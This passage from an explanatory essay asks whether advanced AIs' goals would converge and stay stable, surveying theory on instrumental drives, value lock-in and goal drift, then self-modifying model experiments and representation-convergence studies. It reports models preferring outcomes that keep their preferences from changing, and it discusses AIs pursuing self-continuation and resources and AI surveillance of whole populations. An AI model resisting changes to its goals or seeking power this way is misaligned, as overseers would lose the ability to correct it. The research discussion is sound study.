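Omohundro called his exceptions odd cases, but commitments might be common in a world with several powerful AIs, because they would have many deals to make. Bargaining could then change the AIs' goals fairly often, and might make those goals more alike.

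Omohundro also expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI to converge on being what economists call a rational agent, which ranks all outcomes on a single scale. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Rivals can also exploit such inconsistencies, so an AI that could inspect its own code would have a reason to remove them all. Bostrom was less sure, since an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit an inconsistency gains little by removing it. Even if Omohundro is right, two rational agents could rank outcomes in opposite orders.

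### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

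If agents protect their goals and intelligence doesn't determine what those goals are, the goals of advanced AIs would be stable but wouldn't converge. Suppose one laboratory builds an AI to count grains of sand, another builds one to calculate pi, and both AIs improve themselves for a million years without interference. Each would still have the goal its makers chose at the start.

The two AIs might be hard to tell apart for much of that time. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, gaining knowledge, improving technology and acquiring resources. Both AIs might spend thousands of years building power stations and spacecraft, and an observer would see the difference only when they began to use what they had gathered for their final goals.

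The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an AI could possibly have. Bostrom wrote that it doesn't imply every goal is equally easy to build into an AI, and he thought simple goals like counting sand would be easier than human ones. Developers might still give most AIs similar goals, for example by training them on the same human writing. Whether they do depends on how companies build AI, and researchers have begun to study this by measuring the values of current models.

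### Whether able reasoners would agree about morality

Some philosophers think better reasoning would make goals converge. If reasoning can discover moral truths, highly intelligent AIs might discover the same ones, just as mathematicians who have never met often prove the same theorem. If understanding a moral truth also moves whoever understands it to act on it, the AIs might end up with the same goals. They would also have no reason to abandon a goal they knew to be correct. Of all the arguments about goals, this one comes closest to predicting a final form, because it implies both convergence and stability.

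The idea that advanced AIs would converge on the same goals by discovering moral truths assumes that such truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can find them, and that finding them changes what an agent wants. David Hume denied the last of these in the eighteenth century. He thought a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an AI could know that cruelty is wrong and not care.

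Bostrom's reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully understands them, an AI could be excellent at planning but lack something else that full understanding requires. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be excellent at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays and at unrelated tasks such as designing bridges.

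Predicting a moral judgement doesn't require sharing it. An atheist historian may know exactly which acts a medieval monk would have considered sinful, and feel no pull to avoid them. A defender of moral convergence therefore needs more than the claim that an AI able to do all human intellectual work would have to understand moral arguments, if only to predict how people will behave.

This reply shows that a superintelligence without morality is possible, which refutes the claim that all capable reasoners must converge. It leaves open whether most would. Human history is weak evidence either way. Nearly every country has abolished slavery, for example, but people share a biology, and the countries influenced one another.

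Even if moral truth attracts everyone who looks for it, some people may refuse to look. A ruler who suspected that further thought would change the state's values could forbid it. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the philosopher describes the best possible future as a narrow target that people would have to aim at deliberately and could very well miss.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

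An AI's goal can last and still have no effect on the world if others overpower the AI. The most detailed argument that power could last as well is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that once AGI exists, people could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. They claim that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

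Such an institution would first have to preserve its values exactly. Writing is a poor way to do this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think about a technology they never imagined. But an institution could store an AI that had discussed the founders' values with them at length, or even copies of the founders' minds, and run them whenever a new question arose.

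The institution could keep the stored AI free of errors by comparing several copies and correcting any bit that differs from the majority. Suppose the AI consists of a trillion 16-bit numbers, each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, and the institution compares the copies once a year. An error would become permanent only if the same bit flipped in most of the copies in the same year.

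| Copies | Chance that a given bit goes wrong in a year | Wrong bits expected in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | nearly every bit affected |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | about 48 billion |
| 7 | about 3.5 in 10²³ | about 0.6 |
| 9 | about 1.3 in 10²⁸ | about 0.000002 |

Nine copies would therefore probably preserve the whole AI perfectly for a billion years. As with backup copies of an uploaded mind, the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

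Next, the institution would need staff who stayed loyal. Human officials have their own ambitions, and their successors may have different beliefs. AIs could do all the essential work instead, but they would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The institution could frequently reset its AIs to a thoroughly tested version. To judge difficult cases, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each the same evidence in a different order, and take a majority vote. AIs with little exposure to new ideas could also supervise those with more.

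In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares restarting the original AI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them about the American Constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

Last, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. It could spread its computers over the whole Earth so that no local disaster destroyed them all, and power them without sunlight in case an asteroid impact darkened the sky. It could also use AI to watch everyone. Finnveden's team estimated in 2022 that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a round-the-clock AI guard for each of 8 billion people would have cost some $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's economic output. If the price fell tenfold each decade, which is within the historical range they give, the cost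 would be $7 trillion a year after 20 years. They doubt that an institution would need nearly this much surveillance.

They consider the arguments about memory and survival solid, but the argument about loyalty less certain, because nobody yet knows how to make an AGI reliably adopt the goals its makers intend. Setting aside the danger of meeting aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

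History seems to count against them, because no government has lasted even a few thousand years unchanged. They answer that governments have fallen to foreign armies, rebellions, new technologies and the deaths of leaders, and that AGI could remove all of these causes. Removing just one might do little to make a regime last. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

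### From ten years of power to a million

The institution needn't be able to secure itself permanently from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can at first secure itself for only 10 years. It uses those years to secure itself for the next 20, then uses those 20 to prepare for the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea of escape velocity in ageing research.

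The comparison also shows how the process could fail. Suppose the government has a 5% chance of losing power in each of these periods, however long it is. It would have about a 42% chance of lasting 17 periods (1.3 million years) and a 25% chance of lasting 27 (1.3 billion years). It would almost certainly fall in the end, for the same reason that a person whose risk of death falls only as 1/t eventually dies. To have any chance of lasting forever, it would have to keep lowering the risk per period as well as lengthening the periods.

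MacAskill describes several other ways in which early events could have permanent effects:

- Rulers could design the next generation, human or artificial, to approve of the system it was born into. They would then need no secret police.
- People could edit their own minds so that nothing would ever shake their religion or politics.
- Inventors could run out of major things to invent, which would end one of the main causes of upheaval.
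- Star systems could prove much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first could keep them.

He thinks some of this has a reasonable chance of happening within our lifetimes. He estimates that the variance in how good the long-run future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement, since nobody can measure that variance.

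MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins. The ball always settles in one slot, but it could have settled in any other. He suggests that America's founders may turn out to have shaped the far future, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds its institutions on their ideas.

Finnveden and colleagues offer a further reason to expect goals and power to settle. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance that it has done so is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000. But the argument holds only if the state is permanent. If society also had a 0.01% chance each year of leaving such a state, it would spend about 91% of the time in such states but would keep leaving and entering them.

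### Successors that nobody can vouch for

An AI that protects its goals must also make sure any successor it builds will share them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) that this is difficult for an AI that requires proof of it.

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that reasons by the same rules. The AI can't check all of its successor's actions in advance, because the successor will face situations the AI didn't foresee. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since both use the same rules, the AI would have to prove that its own rules never prove an unsafe action safe.

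Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, implies that an AI with consistent rules can't prove that everything those rules prove is true. If □P means "the rules can prove P", the theorem states that rules that can prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) can also prove P itself. An AI that could prove □P → P for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including "this reactor is safe" when it isn't, so its rules would be inconsistent.

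The AI could vouch for a successor with weaker rules, but that successor could vouch only for one with even weaker rules. An AI that started with ten levels of rules would run out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem. They also left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to trust a modified version of itself.

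The theorem doesn't show that goals will drift. Engineers trust aircraft without proving that they can't crash, and an AI could likewise test its successor instead of requiring a proof. But testing leaves some risk, which accumulates over generations. If each new generation has a 99.99% chance of keeping the original goal, the chance that the goal survives 10,000 generations is about 37%.

Comparing each generation with a stored original, as well as with the previous generation, would stop small errors from accumulating unnoticed. But the original may not understand what a much more advanced successor is doing. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the institution could avoid this problem by never improving its AI, and could even halt all progress in technology and philosophy. Such an institution could be very stable, but if it halted progress too early, it might be unable to leave the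 Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

### Goals that stop making sense

Copying a goal perfectly preserves its words but not necessarily what they refer to. Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent defines its goal in terms of the things in its model of the world. When it replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not include some of those things, and the agent can't make plans until it has decided what the goal now means.

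Suppose someone in 1700 had built an AI to protect all the fish in the sea, at a time when many people counted whales as fish. Once the AI learned that whales are mammals, it could stop protecting them because they were never fish, or keep protecting them because its makers had wanted whales protected. The original instruction is compatible with either choice. Two exact copies of the AI could choose differently if one learned about whale anatomy first and the other read its makers' letters first. An AI built to keep humans alive would face a harder version of this choice if it had to decide whether an uploaded mind was a living human.

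De Blanc discusses ways to translate an old goal into a new picture of the world, and argues that AIs would need a well-defined procedure for doing so. Bostrom mentions such translation in a footnote as something an agent might do, but doesn't treat it as a serious threat to stability. Finnveden and colleagues count it among the causes of drift that seem especially hard to handle.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig goes further. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, rejects what he calls the finality argument, the view that a rational agent never changes its final goal. He considers two simple objections to that view and admits that neither is conclusive:

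- People sometimes change their deepest aims, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders of the finality argument reply that people never had a clear final goal in the first place, because evolution left them with a muddle of competing drives.
- Reconsidering a foolish goal seems to be a sign of intelligence. They reply that this may be true only of human intelligence.

His main objection is that goals aren't separate from beliefs, though the finality argument assumes they are. What an agent believes can affect what its goal means, as with the fish. He takes up another philosopher's question about whether, if an AI turned the whole world into paper clips, they would still be paper clips with no paper left to hold and nobody to use them. Beliefs can also affect whether the agent still considers the goal worth pursuing. People who have devoted their lives to serving a god may give up that aim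 if they stop believing the god exists.

A defender could reply that these people always had a deeper goal, perhaps to do what is right, and that only their beliefs about how to achieve it changed. The computer scientist Dennis (2020), in the commentary *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, takes Totschnig to mean that an agent's values would control how it changes its goals. The dispute would then be about the values, which could be as fixed as the finality argument supposes goals to be. The Ethics Blog (2022) objects that Totschnig, who warns against projecting today's specialised AI onto the future, instead projects onto it humans' flattering picture of themselves as free and self-critical.

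Totschnig claims only that a general AI may well revise its goals. That is enough to cast doubt on very long stability, unless someone can build AIs whose goals are separate from everything they learn. Goal revision would also make convergence somewhat more plausible. If agents' goals depend on their pictures of the world, and all agents are learning about the same world, their goals might become more alike as their pictures did. How much more alike would depend on how much of the original goals survived each revision.

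### What competition selects for

Goals that lead their owners to gain more resources and make more copies of themselves will become more common, even if nobody chooses a common goal. Robin Hanson applied this to space travel in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). At each star, settlers choose how much of the local material to spend on launching the next ships. Those who spend the most and leave the soonest reach the next stars first. After many stops, the settlers at the frontier descend from those who cared most about travelling on, whatever the first expedition wanted.

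Hutter made a similar argument about software in his article on whether intelligence has an upper limit. He expected competition between programs in a virtual world to favour those that sought to survive and spread, and to push them towards a society of AIXIs. Their goals and design would then have converged, but they would still be rivals. The proof that AIXI is the best possible agent also doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a computer could simulate the world around the agent, and no computer could simulate a world that contained another AIXI.

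Selection for resource-seekers might therefore settle everyone's goals but not their behavior. In side-blotched lizards, aggressive orange-throated males take mates from blue-throated males, blue-throated males guard their mates well against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak past the orange-throated ones. Each type becomes common and then gives way to the next, and the cycle never ends. AIs that competed by force, caution and deception could cycle in the same way. This sort of pressure can prevent any one form from winning, although Moravec expected it to make everyone alike.

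Selection might not determine which goals prevail. An AI that cares about human happiness and one that cares about paper clips both have reason to gather resources first and spend them later. If both are equally patient and equally skilled, neither goal has an advantage. Finnveden and colleagues list this equality among the conditions under which the world's values might stabilise without any special effort. Selection would favour one goal over the other only if the goals affected performance, for example if the AI that cares about happiness kept stopping to help people.

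How much such differences matter depends on how growth works. If two groups start equally rich and one's wealth grows by 2% a year while the other's grows by 1%, the first will be about 19,000 times as rich after 1,000 years. But nothing can expand faster than light, so resources can't keep growing by a fixed percentage forever. If the two groups spread through space in opposite directions, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 98%, the faster one would control only about 3% more space, and that percentage would never increase.

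However, if they set out from the same planet in all directions, the faster group would reach every star first, and would get to the far side of the Galaxy about 1,000 years earlier. If whoever reached a star first kept it, the faster group would get nearly everything. Selection would be intense while the stars were unclaimed. After that, it might almost stop if owners could defend what they had, and the winners' other values would last along with their speed.

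Lock-in and selection work against each other. Selection requires variety, which exact copying reduces, and competitors, which a single dominant institution could suppress. If AIs compete hard for centuries before anyone gains that much power, selection may determine which values last. If someone gains it early, whoever happens to be in charge may choose them instead.

### The delay between stars

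On Earth a signal can reach anyone within a fraction of a second. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, and the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. An authority on one side would learn of events on the other side 100,000 years after they happened, and its reply would take another 100,000 years to arrive.

Suppose each settled star system has a constant yearly chance λ of abandoning the authority's values. The news takes d years to reach the authority, and a correction takes d years to arrive. A system then stays loyal for 1/λ years on average and disloyal for 2d years, so it is disloyal for a fraction 2d/(2d + 1/λ) of the time.

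| Distance from the authority | Wait for a correction | Share out of line if 1 in 10,000 drifts each year | If 1 in a million drifts each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years | 8.4 years | 0.08% | 0.0008% |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 17% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 95% | 17% |

These figures rest on assumptions that favor the authority: messages and warships travel at the speed of light, every correction works, and disloyal systems don't hide what they are doing. If star systems are easy to defend, many corrections would fail. One authority could plausibly keep nearby star systems alike, but it could govern the whole Galaxy only if its outposts rarely drifted and so needed little correction.

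Finnveden and colleagues rely on that possibility. Each expedition would carry its own exact copy of the founding values and its own means of enforcing them. If two branches met after a million years and their methods had diverged, they could follow a procedure the founders had set in advance. The branches would be alike because of their common origin, without anyone keeping them alike. The chance of drift at each star would have to be below about 1 in 10¹⁷ a year to expect less than one case of drift among the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars over a million years.

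Neighbours could make this easier by correcting one another, since stars a few light years apart could exchange messages within a decade or so. But neighbours might tolerate small differences, which can add up over a long chain. For example, villagers all the way from Portugal to Italy could once understand people in the next village, but a Portuguese farmer and an Italian one could not understand each other. To prevent such drift, every system would have to compare itself with the stored original as well as with its neighbours.

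New questions would cause problems even without any drift. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with complicated values would do best to have one central body interpret them, as far as the speed of light allows. But across the Galaxy, a ruling would arrive 200,000 years after the question, so local copies would have to decide for themselves. With different evidence, they might decide differently and then build on those decisions.

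In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. Civilizations in separate groups of galaxies could then no longer correct one another. Each could keep its values without interference, but none could find out whether the others had kept theirs.

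## What present AI systems show about convergence

No existing AI can redesign itself completely, but researchers have started to test the idea on a smaller scale. They have let models rewrite their own instructions or code, compared how different models store information, and checked whether the models' answers and preferences are becoming more alike.

Several of these experiments have found that models are similar or stable. The models might be similar because they are approaching one best design, as Yampolskiy predicted, or because companies train them on much the same web pages by much the same methods. Researchers should check whether shared training explains the similarity before treating it as evidence for Yampolskiy's prediction.

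### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopted or dropped it. The model could declare itself finished at any time. Otherwise, the run normally ended after 20 new versions.

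Each model had three tasks: do whatever it liked, make itself happier, and make itself better. It had to decide what "happier" and "better" meant. Each model did each task three times, for a total of 54 runs. The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring itself finished.

| Model | Free choice | Become happier | Become better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
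| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the task. Stroganov calls stopping "convergence", but it is evidence of stability, because a model can stop without ending up like other models.

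The models that carried on changed their prompts in different ways. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions. The prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words long, but GPT-4o kept replacing about 30% of the prompt's vocabulary, often swapping one grand adjective for another. Grok-4 kept adding virtues to a list and called adding "health literacy" a genuine step forward. GPT-5.1, trying to become happier, gave itself more and more permissions to feel glad, until one prompt reached 2,813 words. Gemini-3 Pro invented a character called the Weaver, replaced it with the Gardener and then with others, and came back to the Weaver a few versions later. This return to an earlier character resembles the cycle of lizard types more than progress towards a final form.

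Stroganov tested whether a sample of the prompt changes that models made when trying to improve themselves led to better answers. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under both the old and new prompts. It then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and its choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the old prompt in 8 of 18 and the new one in 3. Claude Opus preferred the new prompt in 7 of 10, but most of those wins came from the first prompt it wrote.

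So a process that never stops may not be improving anything, and stopping doesn't show that a model has found its best prompt. Claude Opus rejected 72% of its drafts and GPT-4o less than 4%, a difference that may come from how self-critical their training made them. None of the models accounted for chance when comparing two test conversations. This is a serious omission, since a chess programmer may need thousands of games to confirm a small improvement to a program.

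Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in the prompts from at least five of each model's nine runs. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. The shared values were already in the first prompt each model wrote, so rewriting didn't make the models converge.

Stroganov also measured how much the final prompts overlapped, dividing the number of values that two prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models. Five of the models were still available, and Stroganov asked them about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The simplest explanation is that the models kept the values they learned in training, and every company trains its assistant to be honest and clear.

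The rewriting changed only the prompts and not the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so no model could have lost what it had learned. Stroganov measured values by what the prompts said rather than by how the models behaved, and there were only three runs per condition. Companies may also have given their models hidden instructions that affected the results. Claude helped write the paper, which Stroganov acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

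The main limitation for the question of convergence is that every run began with an empty prompt. Runs that all start from the same point can't show whether there is one stable end state or several. Repeating the experiment with some runs starting from a prompt that encourages flattery and others from one that encourages bluntness would take few resources and show whether they end up alike.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

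Researchers from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit software. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive. That agent studied its failures and edited its own code to produce a new agent. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive and could produce others later.

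*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects published results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the score rose from 20% to 50%. The language model didn't change, so the whole gain came from better tools and working methods.

Versions of the system with one part removed did worse. One version always built on the best agent so far and reached only 39.7%. This fits the argument about local optima, because some of the best agents must have descended from agents that weren't the best at the time. Another version, whose agents couldn't improve the way they made improvements, scored 39%.

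The published figures compare the first agent with the best one after 80 rounds, so they don't show whether progress was levelling off. They are more useful for judging whether the agents ended up alike. The researchers developed one line of agents on SWE-bench Verified and another on Polyglot, a test with exercises in several programming languages, then tried the best agent from each line on the other test.

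| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14.2% |
| Best agent developed on SWE-bench Verified | 50% | 28.9% |
| Best agent developed on Polyglot | 24.5% | 30.7% |

The scores suggest that the two lines did not reach the same design. They nearly match on Polyglot, but on SWE-bench Verified one agent solved twice as many problems as the other. The two tests used different language models, which may explain some of the gap. Even within one line, two agents that tried to edit files more precisely did so in different ways and scored 23.3% and 40.5%.

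Some of the individual improvements look like convergence. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to summarise long histories and to write several solutions before choosing one. Human engineers had already given their own coding agents similar features. Perhaps these are good ideas that any capable designer would find, but the language model's training data may also have included descriptions of them.

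Good's argument assumes that better machines are also better designers. The paper on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from late 2025, reports that this often fails for coding agents. An agent's own test score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be, so the system chooses parents by their descendants' results instead.

### Whether AI research sustains itself

An intelligence explosion would need AI to improve the language models as well as the tools around them, and each improvement would have to lead to the next. Suppose people make one unit of progress, through their own research or by buying more chips, and this lets AI add g more units. Those g units let AI add g² more, then g³, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − g). With g = 0.5, AI doubles the effect of each advance people make, and with g = 0.9 it multiplies the effect by ten, but progress still dies away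 once people stop contributing. AI research sustains itself only if g stays at 1 or above.

AI has already helped to train its successors. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models write and test programs, had sped up one important step in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. If every generation of Gemini cut the time by another 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve it.

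AI now does much more of the research at the leading companies, but g can't be calculated from its share of the work. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go five times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the AI's work. Companies have also been buying far more chips, which would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing.

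People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since, so the 19% is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to prefer measurements to estimates. A company could give two similar teams the same chips and problems, give one team its newest AI and the other last year's, and compare their progress. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether the gains were growing or shrinking.

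### Whether models store information in the same way

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Items that the network treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar. Huh and his colleagues expected this even of models trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, because all the data comes from the same world. One reason they gave for the convergence was that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them.

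Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, a vision model listed the ten most similar pictures, and a language model listed the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score was the average overlap between the two lists, so two matches out of ten would score 0.2. Scores were higher for stronger language models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one pair of models and got 0.135, compared with about 0.01 expected from random lists.

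The researchers then enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, and the score fell to 0.008. With only 1,024 pictures, both models may match a photograph of a car to another car because there is nothing closer. With millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model can find a caption about the same make, so their lists of nearest items differ. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed steady as the collection grew. They concluded that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

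Huh's team had predicted that better language models would match vision models more closely, but this trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend partly continued when they measured ability by common-sense tests or word prediction. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, recent models no longer followed it, and agreement with vision models seemed to have levelled off.

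Another objection is that large models can look alike just because they are large. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gave two reasons. Wider models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and some measures can make long lists look similar even when they are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models, which have more layers, have more chances of a lucky match.

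To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that the pairs made no sense, and computed the score again many times. They took the level that these meaningless scores rarely exceeded as the new zero:

corrected score = (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold).

With a threshold of 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17, and any score below the threshold becomes zero. After this adjustment, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of the maps' overall shape, but stayed near 0.85 on the test of nearest neighbours. These results led to a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models come to agree on which items are close to each other but not on the distances.

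*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) pointed out that the measures that kept their trend differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale. It proposed that, across the whole map, relations between items converge while exact distances don't. Part of the evidence was a tree that joins all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeated the older test.

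Shi and colleagues also defended the original hypothesis. They showed that Gröger's correction can itself remove a trend, because it uses the best match among many layers, and how high that match is by chance varies between models. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity still tended to rise with size after correction. They consider it open whether the overall maps converge. They also attribute at least part of the drop in Koepke's experiment to the ten nearest neighbours lying closer together in a larger collection. That helps explain the drop but doesn't show that the models agree on the details.

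Agreement is much stronger among language models. Koepke's team compared how six of them arranged captions within a single category, such as one breed of dog, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 even between models from different families. Those models have the most training material in common, and that overlap could easily explain the agreement.

### What happens when models share less training

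Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, directly tested the effect of shared training data. They trained pairs of small models on sets of examples that overlapped by 0 to 100%. With a few exceptions, the more examples two models shared, the more similar their representations were.

Another experiment varied the task but kept the data the same. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. In one pair of models, one learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In other pairs, the tasks overlapped partly or completely. Models with more similar tasks became more alike. The link between overlap and similarity was strongest when data and tasks overlapped together.

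This supports the shared-training explanation, but it also supports Huh's reasoning about tasks. Models may become alike because companies choose to give them the same tasks, or because any highly capable AI would have to do the same tasks, in which case the likeness would arise without anyone intending it. The experiment can't show which is true, because the researchers set the tasks themselves. They also used only small models and compared only models of the same type.

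Repeating it with large models would be difficult, since nearly all of them learn from the internet. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) states that completely independent training data are unattainable at that scale, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open question. It does show that the similarity comes from training rather than from the design of the networks, because untrained models of the same types had almost no similarity on its measure.

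*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on whatever structure produces their training data. Under this reading, if all companies use similar data, their models could become alike without finding the best way to represent the world.

Even the strong version of the hypothesis concerns what models know, not what they want.

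### Whether answers and preferences become alike

Language models can give very similar answers even when a question has no single best answer. For the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots. In one test, they asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver.

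There is no single best metaphor for time, so intelligence can't explain why the models converged on the river. They probably learned it from human writing, where it is very common, and training that rewards answers people like may have made them repeat it more often. The result shows that models from different companies can become very similar where no optimum exists, so similarity alone is weak evidence of an optimum. There could still be a common optimum for engineering or mathematics.

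Evidence about preferences bears more directly on the final-form claim. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving a life, and used the choices to estimate how highly each model valued each outcome. More capable models chose more consistently, and their values were more similar to one another's. They were also less likely to choose outcomes in which their preferences would later change, as the theory of goal protection predicts, though these choices were hypothetical.

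Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that small changes in a question can alter a model's apparent values, and that forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference when it has none. When they allowed a neutral answer, the model often chose it. Consistent answers to forced choices may therefore not reflect a real preference.

Even if the models' preferences are real, shared training data could explain why they grow more alike as the models become more capable. A more capable model learns more from the same data, including what people usually think about money, health and death. Weak models might reproduce these opinions with different errors, and those differences would shrink as the models became more accurate. This could happen even if intelligence didn't favour any particular values.

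In 2025, Anthropic reported an unusually clear end state in tests where two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no assigned task. In nearly all of these conversations, the copies soon turned to the nature of consciousness. They usually went on to thank each other and praise the unity of all things, and many conversations ended in emoji or silence. Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way.

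An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. This is therefore evidence of both convergence and stability, but only within conversations between copies of one model. A small bias could produce it. If each reply were 10% more rapturous than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as rapturous as the start. Exchanging silent messages is presumably not the best use of a superintelligence, so an end state that a system reliably reaches need not be optimal.

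### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The best test would compare models that share nothing in their training, at several levels of ability. Researchers could also vary how much training the models share while keeping their ability the same. They could also let models with different designs and goals improve themselves.

| Experiment | If shared training explains the likeness | If a common optimum explains it |
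|---|---|---|
| Raise the ability of models that share no training | They stay about as different as before | They become more alike |
| Let models share more training without changing their ability | They become more alike | They change little |
| Let models with different designs and goals improve themselves separately | They stay different | They become more alike |

Both explanations may be partly right. If so, the first two experiments would each find some effect, and comparing the sizes of those effects would show which cause mattered more.

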